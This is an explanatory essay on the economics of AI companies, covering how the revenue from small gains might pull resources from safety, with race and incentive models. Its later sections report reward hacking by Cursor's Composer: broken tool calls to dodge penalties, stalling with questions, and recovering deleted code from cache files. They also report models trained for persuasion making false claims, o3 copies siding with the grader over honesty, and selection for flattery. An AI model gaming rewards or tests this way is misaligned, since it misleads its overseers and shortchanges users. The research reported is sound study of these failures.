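With OpenAI's revenue at $50 billion a year, a change that raised it by 1% would bring in another $500 million a year, almost 28 times what Microsoft expected to earn from making Bing 100 milliseconds faster. If a researcher costs, say, $2 million a year, a team of 50 costs $100 million a year, and the added revenue would pay for five such teams.

$500 million would cover less than five days of Anthropic's spending on computing power. Its bill for chips, data centers and related costs came to almost $10 billion in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. A 1% gain is therefore a bargain if it comes from a clever change to the training data, but it may lose money if it takes a month of a company's chips.

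The $500 million is also revenue, not profit, and serving more customers takes more chips. At the 60% margin Zhang and colleagues use as an illustration, $300 million would be left.

The gain also may not last a year. Zhang and colleagues estimate that in a market that isn't growing, a frontier version's lifetime revenue is only about 0.4 times its annualized revenue just after launch. If the 1% gain disappears along with the version, it brings in about $200 million in total, before costs. It could bring in considerably more if the market keeps growing, or if the company can use the same method in its next version.

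The biggest difficulty is that an A/B test usually measures use, and the calculation assumes that revenue rises in step with it. Most people who use ChatGPT probably pay nothing. Sacra estimates that it had more than a billion weekly users in August 2026. Even if all of OpenAI's $50 billion a year came from $20-a-month subscriptions, it would have about 208 million subscribers, or only about one user in five. Some of the revenue comes from businesses that pay by use, so the true share is lower unless many subscribers are on cheaper plans. If a change leads free users to send 1% more messages, OpenAI's costs go up and its subscription revenue stays the same, at least until some of those users subscribe.

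The $50 billion figure is partly a forecast. Landymore explains that OpenAI adds revenue from active subscriptions to a projection, based on recent data, of how much customers will use its products over a year. A busy month can raise the annualized figure even if revenue over the following year falls short of it.

### Subscriptions, usage fees and advertising

According to Sacra, Anthropic earned $26.3 billion from usage fees in the first nine months of 2026, or 79% of its revenue, and $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Usage revenue rises when customers give the model more work or longer tasks, so the most important metric for the company is the number of tokens people pay for.

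A model that takes more tokens to do the same job also earns more per job, but customers seem to notice the extra cost. Zhang and colleagues found that developers made much less use of models that reason at length before answering than of other models with the same capability and price per token. They think this is because the extra reasoning makes each task more expensive.

Usage fees also tend to come from a few very large customers. Anthropic's five largest brought in about a quarter of its revenue. An A/B test that weights every user equally reveals almost nothing about these customers, and a test that measures revenue would need an enormous number of users because spending varies so much between customers. A large customer may also leave for reasons unrelated to the model's quality. Sacra cites a Forbes report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending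 to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

A subscriber to Claude's basic plan pays $20 a month for any number of messages up to a limit. Each additional message uses some of Anthropic's computing power and brings in no more revenue. The company gains when a free user subscribes, when a subscriber renews, or when someone who keeps reaching the limit moves to a plan at $100 or $200 a month. Conversion and retention therefore indicate subscription revenue better than usage does, and the most profitable subscriber values the product but uses it little.

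Advertising lets AI companies earn money from free users. OpenAI has begun testing ads in ChatGPT's free version and its Go plan, and a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal that the advertising business was "scaling rapidly". Anthropic has promised to keep Claude free of ads. If OpenAI earns money each time it shows an ad, more use by free users raises revenue, which makes the 1% calculation more realistic. But OpenAI then also has a reason to prefer long visits and questions about things people might buy.

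Suppose a company improves its model so that a job that used to take two messages now takes one. A customer who pays by the token gets the same job done for less, so the company's revenue falls unless the customer finds more work for the model. If use rises about as much in percentage terms as the cost of a job falls, which is roughly what Demirer and colleagues' estimate implies, revenue stays about the same. A subscriber pays the same fee, costs the company less in computing, and is probably more likely to renew. If ads pay for the service, the company loses a chance to show one. In all of these cases, an A/B test that counted messages would record the improvement as a loss.

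## Why would high returns on small gains draw resources away from safety?

A company that can earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a 1% gain has a strong incentive to look for another. It won't necessarily do less safety work, because it could hire more people and do more of both. Economists have several theories of why the search for gains might still draw resources away from safety. Each theory's assumptions fit some resources and some kinds of safety work better than others.

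### Dividing a budget between capability and safety

Suppose a company has a budget of 100, and spends x of it on making its model more capable and y on making it safer. It wants to maximize

a·ln x + b·ln y

The logarithm, ln, gives spending diminishing returns, so each additional unit adds less than the one before. Raising capability spending by 1% is worth about a/100 to the company, and raising safety spending by 1% is worth about b/100.

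The company does best when the last unit spent on capability brings the same return as the last unit spent on safety, which means a/x = b/y. Safety therefore gets 100 × b/(a + b). If a is 9 and b is 1, safety gets 10. If capability becomes twice as valuable, so that a is 18, safety gets only 5.3. Safety work is as useful as before, but the company cuts it nearly in half because spending on capability now earns more.

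This result depends on the fixed budget. Suppose instead that the company can raise unlimited capital at a cost of 1 per unit. It then maximizes a·ln x + b·ln y − x − y by spending on each purpose until the last unit returns only what it cost, which happens at x = a and y = b. When a doubles from 9 to 18, capability spending also doubles, while safety spending stays at 1. Safety's share of the total still falls from 10% to 5.3%, as it did with the fixed budget. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that capability work is taking resources from safety.

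Most resources lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the cost of one more unit rises in proportion to what the company already uses. If the company starts with a total of 100, doubling a makes it expand to about 138 and cut safety from 10 to about 7.3. Money is probably closest to the free-capital case, since a fast-growing company can borrow or sell shares. The chips a company has this week and the working hours of its most senior people are fixed. If capital is easy to raise, we should expect safety teams to lose chips and executives' attention before they lose money for salaries.

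A profitable improvement also has to use scarce resources to draw them away from other work. Bing's ad headline took one engineer a few days, so nearly everyone else could work on other things. Meta's ad model is a better candidate for drawing resources away, because its supply of training chips doubled. The effect on safety depends on the return on the next engineer or the next thousand chips, after the company has made the easy improvements.

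Safety can also make capability more valuable. A bank might let a model draft emails but not move money until it trusts the model to resist being tricked, so a more capable model is worth much more to the bank if it is also safe. Suppose this effect accounts for half of safety's value to the AI company at the start, so that b = 0.5 + a/18. When a doubles from 9 to 18, b rises from 1 to 1.5. Under the fixed budget, safety gets 7.7 instead of 5.3. With free capital, safety spending rises by half. If the effect accounted for all of safety's value, safety would keep its 10% share however profitable capability became.

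That is plausible for safety that customers notice, such as fewer invented facts. It is less plausible for research on loss of control, which customers can't easily judge. Even with plentiful capital and a constant safety budget, risk may rise over time because a more capable model can do more harm.

### Work that is easy to measure

The budget example treats the company as a single person who knows what safety is worth. Real companies rely on employees, who respond to what the company rewards. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who wants a worker to do several tasks but can measure the results of only some. One of its examples is paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Critics expected this to make teachers concentrate on the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

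In the model, the worker puts effort t₁ into a task the employer can measure and t₂ into one it can't. The worker's personal cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for measured results. The worker shifts effort toward whichever task pays more, and so will do both only if they pay equally well at the margin. The employer can't pay a bonus for results it can't measure, so any bonus for the measured task draws all of the worker's effort away from the unmeasured one.

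Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and divide it between tasks as the employer asks. If the unmeasured task is essential, the employer does best to pay a fixed wage and no bonus. They use this to explain why contracts for home repairs seldom reward builders for finishing on time. A builder in a hurry will be less careful, and the homeowner can easily check the date but will find it harder to verify that the work was done carefully.

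The result is less extreme when the two tasks don't compete for exactly the same effort. The best bonus for the measured task is then proportional to

B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder each task becomes as the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the unmeasured task gets harder as the worker does more of it. The employer should reduce the bonus if the tasks compete (C₁₂ is positive) and increase it if each task makes the other easier (C₁₂ is negative). For example, an engineer who builds better logs to find out why users leave may also make harmful conversations easier to find.

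At an AI company, a product team can show within a week or two that its change raised retention by 0.3%, but a researcher who has made a model less likely to deceive people can't show which incidents this prevented. If the company promotes people for measured gains, ambitious employees will tend to choose product work over safety work, even if the company's leaders want both kinds of work done.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest two remedies. An employer can give measurable tasks to one worker and hard-to-measure tasks to another, and pay bonuses only to the first. It can also restrict what workers do instead of rewarding them for doing something else. An AI company applies the first remedy when it sets up a separate safety team whose pay doesn't depend on growth, and the second when it lets a failed evaluation block a launch. But a separate team still needs chips, and the executives who allocate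 them also have measured targets, such as quarterly revenue.

Some evidence suggests that employers anticipate the problem. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research finding that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff than to use independent agents where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food chains let franchise owners keep at least 90% of sales after royalties, but typically gave managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus for sales or profit. An AI company that valued safety and understood its own incentives could likewise weaken its rewards for product metrics. The multitask model therefore predicts neglect of safety mainly where leaders overlook the problem, or where investors judge the leaders themselves by measured results.

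### How many users it takes to detect a rare harm

The rule of thumb for sample size shows how wide the measurement gap is. To detect a relative rise of r in an outcome that affects a share p of users, a company needs about

n ≈ 16(1 − p)/(r²p)

users in each group. The table applies this to a relative rise of 10%.

| Outcome | Share of users affected | Users needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| Returning within a week | 50% | 1,600 |
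| An uncommon harm | 0.07% | 2.3 million |
| A very rare harm | 1 in a million | 1.6 billion |

Two groups of 1.6 billion would be about three times as many people as use ChatGPT in a week. For rare outcomes, the formula effectively determines how many cases the company must record. To detect a 10% rise, the company needs about 1,600 cases in the control group, however many users that takes. No responsible company would wait for that many cases of a harm such as suicide.

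A typical product test would miss large increases in a harm that affects 0.07% of users. If the test is just large enough to detect a rise in retention from 50% to 50.5%, its control group of 160,000 would include about 112 people affected by the harm. The test could reliably detect only an increase of about 40% or more in the harm. If a change raised retention to 50.5% and the harm by 20%, the test would most likely show a significant gain in retention and no significant increase in the harm. A company that releases changes unless a test finds a problem would release this one.

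Companies with very large platforms can still detect big changes in rare harms. Detecting a doubling of the one-in-a-million harm would take about 24 million users per group, which is feasible for ChatGPT. But the company also has to recognize each case in its logs, and many cases never appear there. If someone uses a chatbot to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner may not be a user, and the fraudster's usage may look like that of a satisfied customer.

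Instead of relying on A/B tests to find rare harms, companies can red-team a model before release, with testers deliberately trying to make it misbehave. A behavior that occurs once in a million ordinary conversations might occur in one of every ten that testers design to provoke it. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) notes that the results depend on who the testers are and what access they have, and that some models behave differently when they recognize a test. In one study it cites, researchers trained models to sound warmer, which made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice but hardly changed their benchmark scores.

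Red-teaming can show that a harm is possible, but it usually doesn't produce an estimate of how many people a change will hurt, which a product manager would need to weigh the harm against a 1% gain in retention.

### When safety helps a company compete

Companies don't need to measure a harm precisely to care about it if it costs them customers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market where it does. One AI company, the provider, sells access to its model to several competing firms. These might be travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about canceling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider and the agencies act in this order:

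1. The provider decides how much data to buy for safety training.
2. Each agency bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each agency decides how much safety training to add with its own data.
4. The agencies decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

a + b/n^β

Here a now stands for the cost with a perfectly trained model, and b for the additional cost of accidents when there has been almost no safety training. The amount of safety training is n, and β determines how quickly more training reduces accidents. If β is 0.5, for example, halving the cost of accidents takes four times as much data. When an agency adds k examples of its own, k + n^ρ replaces n in the formula. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data help less with the agency's particular task than its own examples do.

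Each agency adds data until one more example would cost more than it saves. Competition makes agencies buy more data than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. By Tsoy's formulas, five agencies with moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and a β of 0.5 aim for 76% more safety training than would maximize the industry's profit. That is still slightly less than would maximize the combined gains of the industry and its customers.

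The provider may underinvest because it pays the full cost of its own safety training but receives only part of the benefit through its fees. Suppose the fees are flat subscriptions, the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the agencies also buy some data themselves, the provider buys about a quarter of the amount that would maximize the industry's profit. The agencies would gain as a group by paying it to buy more, but each bargains separately. In this example they make up the shortfall themselves, so the finished chatbots are no less safe, but the industry pays more than it needs to. If the agencies rely entirely on the provider, its underinvestment makes the chatbots less safe.

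Higher returns on capability can increase safety investment in this model. A better AI model lowers a, so the agencies sell more, and each reduction in the accident rate then saves them more money. This matches the case in the budget example where capability makes safety more valuable.

But Tsoy restricts the analysis to ordinary accidents and excludes catastrophic risk. The agencies suffer from ordinary accidents and have enough experience of them to know that training helps. With a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the agencies would not suffer the harm themselves, and they lack the experience to know whether training helps. Tsoy also assumes that more safety training doesn't make the model less useful, because the company has already chosen the best balance between safety and usefulness and more data only brings the model closer to it. Where safety makes a model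 slower or leads it to refuse harmless requests, competition could instead reduce safety training. The analysis also includes only one provider, so it does not cover competition between companies like OpenAI and Anthropic.

The conclusions also depend on details that nobody has measured in real markets. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one provider and one firm with a different cost function, and finds that a weak minimum can make the final product less safe.

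### Racing to be first

Race models assume that most of the prize goes to whoever finishes first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early, simple model in which several teams try to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

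A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. Suppose no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing to a successful rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, where n is the number of teams, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

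s = μ/(en)

or at full safety, s = 1, if the formula gives more than 1. With μ and e both equal to 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. Five teams choose 0.2, and the chance is 80%. If enmity between the two teams falls to 0.5, they choose full safety.

If the two teams in the example know each other's capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. The leading team then chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by e, because any more safety would slow it enough for its rival to catch up. In the example, a team with a lead of 0.05 chooses a safety level of only 0.05. The closest link between race models and marginal improvements is that a small gain decides who wins when rivals are nearly equal, and a company that can't find that gain elsewhere can get it by cutting safety.

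Later models relax the assumption that speed and safety trade off one for one. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023), companies buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. If safety reduces performance only slightly, they stay safe even when their capabilities are similar. If it reduces performance a lot, helping the weaker company catch up makes both put less into safety. In *To regulate or not* (2019), the length of the race matters most. If the race is short, companies that ignore safety are bound to win.

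*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). As more firms enter, each spends a larger share of its resources on speed. In a large enough market, firms keep racing even when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway and so "may as well participate". But when there are few firms, giving each more resources can lower the risk, because they spend some of those resources on safety. In such a market, large profits from small product improvements could make AI development safer.

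Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, separates two reasons labs go too fast. A faster lab is more likely to win the commercial prize, and it bears only part of the danger it creates. In Gan's example, three racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 4.1%. The race for the prize accounts for about 65% of the difference in risk, or 44% if racing is assumed to carry a 25% chance of catastrophe instead of 75%.

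These figures illustrate the model and are not forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into capability research. The calculation therefore shows how much the prize would have to matter to explain such a race, but not whether it matters that much.

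Gan also leaves revenue from customers out of the labs' payoffs, so the model can't be used to estimate the value of a 1% gain in subscriptions. But it does include serving customers as a third use of computing power, alongside capability and safety research. If serving customers becomes more profitable, a lab might take chips from both kinds of research. That would slow both safety work and progress toward more dangerous models, so risk could rise or fall.

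*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave in such races by recruiting them online to play companies in a two-player game. In each round, players saw their opponent's progress and then chose safe or unsafe development. As the title indicates, those who had fallen behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran a game of this kind on language models and gives the rules. Safe development moves a player forward by 1 step and unsafe development by 1.5, but each unsafe choice raises the player's own risk of losing everything at the end. Since the risk falls only on the player who takes it, the game tests how the prize affects players' choices but leaves out harm to others. Company executives may also behave differently from online volunteers.

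### When companies would hold back

Companies that would all lose from a disaster may restrain themselves without being forced to. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) analyzes two firms that can change their speed of development at any time. Safety research advances steadily, at a fraction g of the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm is ahead of safety research, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind the paper studies. If it is high, the firms keep pace with safety research. At intermediate levels, either outcome can sustain itself, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

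The model shows how higher returns favor racing. Let α be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit and β the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it. Starting level with safety, both firms are better off keeping pace with it than racing forever if the risk of disaster is at least

(1 − g)(α − β)

Suppose safety advances at half the top speed of two competing firms, and profits grow by 4% a year when both race. Both firms do better by slowing to the pace of safety if the yearly risk from racing is above 2%. If profits would grow by 8% instead, the risk has to be above 4%. Doubling the return on capability therefore doubles the risk that firms will accept before they would both prefer to slow down.

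Restraint is also harder to sustain when firms can hide their progress, since a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that more information about teams' capabilities made the race more dangerous, but in their model teams choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other later.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a forum post, makes a similar point with simpler mathematics. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Suppose winning is worth W, a disaster means a loss of D, and whoever builds the AI loses control of it with probability q. If the other side has stopped, building alone is worthwhile only if q is below W/(W + D). For someone who thinks disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. If q is above the threshold, each side prefers to stop if it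 is confident the other will. If winning becomes twice as valuable, the threshold rises to 18%. A commenter objected that some people may value winning as much as they fear disaster, which would put the threshold at 50%.

Competition can also make firms release AI too late. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that choose between releasing a possibly unsafe AI now and testing it first. Releasing first gains market share, so both have a reason to release too early. But if their systems are similar, each can learn from what happens to the other's. When private testing is unreliable, a firm may prefer to let its rival find out whether the technology is safe. As the chance that the technology is unsafe rises, the firms go from releasing too early to releasing too late. At very high risk, both test before releasing, which also maximizes their joint profit.

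### Harm to people outside the company

Even a company with no rivals may spend too little on safety if the harm is an externality, meaning that it falls on people other than those who decide. Bengio and colleagues call this a market failure. Companies have less reason to prevent harm that is spread across many people, comes late or is hard to trace to its source. For example, if someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers and the company that built the system may lose nothing.

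In the budget example, safety is worth 1 to the company and capability 9, so safety gets 10%. Suppose the company bears only a quarter of the harm its model does. Safety is then worth 4 to society, and if capability is still worth 9, safety should get 31%. But companies don't capture all the benefits of their models either. If customers gain three dollars for every dollar of profit, capability is worth 36 to society, and the right share for safety is 10% again.

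Choi and colleagues derive an exact condition of this kind for a monopolist deciding when to release a model. The company's interests match society's if the harm to others, divided by the harm the company pays for, equals the benefit to customers divided by the company's profit. The externality argument therefore holds only if others' share of the harm is larger than their share of the benefit. This seems likely for catastrophes, because a company can't lose more than it owns, however many people it hurts. It is doubtful for a faulty translation, because the customer notices the mistake and may not come back.

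Externalities explain why safety spending might be too low, but not why it would fall when small improvements become more profitable. Explaining the fall also requires assuming a fixed budget or a race between companies. Bengio and colleagues describe such a race, in which a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less careful one. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but there is little evidence of how well these work in the long run.

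### What each theory predicts

The theories make different predictions about what happens inside companies, and outsiders could check some of them.

| Theory | Prediction | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | When capability becomes more profitable, safety teams lose chips or staff in absolute terms | Capability teams grow and safety teams keep what they had |
| Free capital | Safety's share falls but its level does not | Safety teams shrink while funding is plentiful |
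| Safety makes capability more valuable | Spending on product safety rises with revenue | Customers neither pay more for safer models nor switch to them |
| Multitask model | Employees move to work with measurable results, most of all where pay and promotion depend on metrics | Hard-to-measure safety work does equally well where such rewards are strong |
| Tsoy's supply chain | Firms that use a model in their own products spend more on its safety when accidents cost them more sales | They rely on the provider's default safeguards even when accidents are costly |
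| Races | Companies test for less time when a close rival is about to release a model | Testing takes as long with a close rival as with a comfortable lead |
| Externalities | Companies do more about harms to customers than about equally serious harms to outsiders | They put similar effort into both |

Nearly all of these theories are compatible with safety getting a falling share of resources, so data on absolute amounts would be more useful. A large funding round would help distinguish some of the theories, since it gives a company more money without making capability more profitable. If a tight budget was holding safety back, safety spending should rise soon afterwards. If the company was spending little on safety because other people bear the harm, new money should make much less difference. Chips would be a better measure than money because they stay scarce for longer.

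Testing times are easier for outsiders to see but harder to interpret. A company may test a model for two weeks instead of two months because it is racing, or because it has automated the tests. One way to tell is to compare testing times for releases that used similar tools, some made just after a rival's announcement and others in a quieter period.

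## How do models and firms learn to game the metrics they are judged by?

The multitask model predicts that people will neglect work that nobody can measure. They may also raise a metric without doing the work it is meant to measure, and an AI model in training may do the same. Economists call the general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart: once a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

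A simple equation shows one reason. Write the metric as

M = V + E

where V is the value the company cares about and E is everything else that moves the metric, including luck. Suppose a company compares many versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest M. If V and E follow independent bell curves of the same width, only about half of the winner's measured advantage will be real. Nobody has to cheat for this to happen. It gets worse if a model or a team can raise E directly, because that is often easier than raising V.

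### Training on live users

Cursor makes a code editor with a built-in AI assistant and trains its own programming model, Composer. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out responses and a reward signal, or score, tells it which of them to repeat. Companies usually do this in simulated coding environments, but Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it. Cursor therefore also trains Composer on how its customers react, in a repeating cycle:

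1. It collects billions of tokens from customers' sessions with the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. It adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds.
3. It runs the new version through automated tests to catch anything that has become worse.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

The cycle takes about five hours, so customers may get several new versions in a day. The speed also helps the training, because customers are reacting to the same version that Cursor is adjusting. Training on reactions to an older version is more likely to push a behavior past the point where it helps.

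In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in customers' code 2.28% more often, customers sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the wait for a response fell by 10.3%. Cursor published these figures without sample sizes or margins of error.

The same training led to reward hacking twice, which means raising the score in a way the designers did not want. In the first case, Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid tool call, the kind of command Composer uses to read files or run programs. Composer began to make broken calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never bring a negative reward.

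Suppose a success scores 1 and a failure scores −1. If Composer has a 30% chance of success, an honest attempt scores 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 on average, so a broken call, which scores 0, is the better choice. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures. In this example, a broken call then scores −1, which makes the honest attempt the better choice.

The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behavior. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and Composer received no penalty for code it had not written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the customer clarifying questions. Cursor wanted some of these questions, since a programmer's request may be ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant that asking was never a bad choice, however often Composer did it. Without a correction, the share of responses with an edit would have dropped steeply. Staff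 noticed the decline while monitoring the model and changed the reward.

A hack like this can also improve the metrics in an A/B test. If Cursor measures the share of edits that stay in the code, a model that attempts only safe edits will score higher while doing less of the customer's work.

Jackson and colleagues think training on live users makes reward hacking more likely but also harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, and nothing contradicts that score. Real customers have work to finish and react badly when the model doesn't help, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

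The argument depends on the reward capturing what users want, a condition Jackson and colleagues state themselves. In both of their examples it didn't, and the hacks worked until staff changed the rules. Staff discovered the excess of questions through monitoring. Composer also gets its feedback within about an hour of suggesting an edit, which is long enough for a customer to notice a missing edit but usually not a security hole.

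Cursor has caught cheating in simulations as well. It trained a later model by deleting features from working programs and having the model rebuild them. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the model once worked out a deleted function's declaration from a leftover cache file. In another case it decompiled Java code to reconstruct an interface it was supposed to do without. Cursor found both cases with AI tools that monitor how the model solves its tasks. Checking how a model earned its score may therefore matter more than whether its users are real or simulated.

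Cursor had a commercial reason to fix these hacks because they made the product worse for paying customers. If a hack had pleased customers while harming them, customers would not have alerted Cursor to the problem.

### Training to win sales, votes and attention

Programmers can usually run code to check it, but readers of a sales pitch often can't check its claims. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) ran a laboratory experiment on what happens when a model trains on the reactions of such readers. Two small open models, Qwen and Llama, wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who compared two texts and chose the one they preferred.

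El and Zou then trained each model on the winning texts. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked texts about new products, candidates and stories for harmful content such as false claims. The table gives the results of the second version. A win rate of 50% would mean readers liked the trained model's texts no better than the untrained model's.

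| Task | Model | Win rate after training | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |

One trained model advertised a watch case as silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. The models did this even though El and Zou had instructed them to be truthful.

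Some of the individual increases could easily be chance. With 1,024 test products and one pitch for each, Llama's pitches with false claims would have risen from about 23 to 27. The rise in Qwen's social media posts with false claims, from about 17 to 49, is much too large to be chance. El and Zou also measured populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behavior. Across both models, nine of the ten measures of harm rose after training. The exception was Llama's social media posts, which became more accurate, so training for attention does not always make a model less truthful.

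El and Zou report in their summary that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. The "sales" are the choices of simulated readers, and the two numbers come from different versions of the training. The version that gained 6.3 points raised deceptive claims by 5.7%. There is some evidence, however, that real people have tastes similar to those of the simulated readers. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the participants chose the trained Llama's description in 520 of 925 cases, or 56%.

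In this experiment, the false claim would benefit the seller and harm the customer. A company that judged the model by sales would see an improvement, at least until customers returned the product or a regulator intervened.

### Training toward the grader's approval

If a grader (the automated process that scores a model in training) rewards the right behavior, a model that pursues high scores acts exactly like one that does what its developers want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart in the laboratory. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety organization Apollo Research, used copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run that included no safety training.

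They trained two duplicates of each copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One duplicate's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, while company leaders wanted honesty. The other's said that the grader rewarded honesty, while the leaders wanted the task finished. Both then took a test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, even though finishing the job meant breaking that promise.

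The duplicates from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when the grader supposedly rewarded finishing the task and 9% when it supposedly rewarded honesty. For the duplicates from early in training, the rates were 40% and 24%. Information about the grader therefore changed the rate by 78 percentage points late in training, compared with 16 points early on. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result.

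Later copies might simply have absorbed the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also invented preferences about trivial matters, such as single or double quotation marks in code. As training went on, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or company leaders. The results changed much less when the documents set users against leaders and didn't involve the grader. The tendency to side with the grader grew clearly in some coding tests, but the change was small or uncertain in others.

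Rewarding a model for cheating seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues tested a version of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. The documents about the grader shifted its coding style by 86 percentage points on average, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 15 points in the version trained to cheat and 2 in the original.

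Customers never used these copies of o3, and OpenAI trained the released version further, so the experiment is evidence about what reinforcement learning can do and only indirect evidence about products. But if a released model kept the tendency, it might behave well in a safety test because it had worked out that the test rewards honesty. Passing would then be weaker evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere, and the company would learn less from the evaluations it pays for.

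### When the release decision does the selecting

A company can also select for a metric that it never uses in training. Suppose a chatbot company makes updates for many reasons, tests each one on users and releases only those that raise retention. Every update has side effects, because a new line in the system prompt or another round of training can affect the answer to any question. Some side effects raise retention by improving the answers, but others may raise it by making the model agree with users more, end every answer with another suggestion or hide uncertainty that might have led users to try a rival. The company keeps both kinds and builds the next update on top of them.

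When a company keeps only the model updates that raise user retention, it is doing a form of optimization that works like natural selection, with the updates supplying the variation. If flattery raises retention, this process can produce a flattering model even when nobody at the company wants one.

The selection pressure from A/B tests is weak. A decision about whether to release a model carries at most about one bit of information, the amount in the answer to a yes-or-no question, while each cycle of Cursor's training draws on billions of tokens. Selection through A/B tests has therefore probably done little to shape models so far.

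Weak pressure can add up if it always points the same way. Suppose each update shifts a model's tendency to flatter by a random amount that correlates at 0.2 with the update's effect on retention. If the company releases only updates that raise retention, the average release increases flattery by 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 standard deviations, where 0.8 is the approximate mean of the positive half of a standard bell curve. After n releases, selection has added about 0.16n. Random shifts alone would typically add up to about √n, which grows more slowly because many of the shifts cancel out.

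In this example, selection becomes the larger influence after about 40 releases. At OpenAI's rate of five major updates to GPT-4o in roughly a year, that would take eight years. A company that also tests its many smaller changes this way could reach 40 much sooner. Product teams also learn more than one bit from a test, since they can study why an update won and use that to design the next one.

OpenAI's April 2025 update, which made its model more flattering, did well in A/B tests before its release. But this case doesn't isolate the effect of selection, because OpenAI had also changed the model's training. The argument's main assumption, that more flattering models retain more users, is easier to examine.

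### Do people prefer a flattering model?

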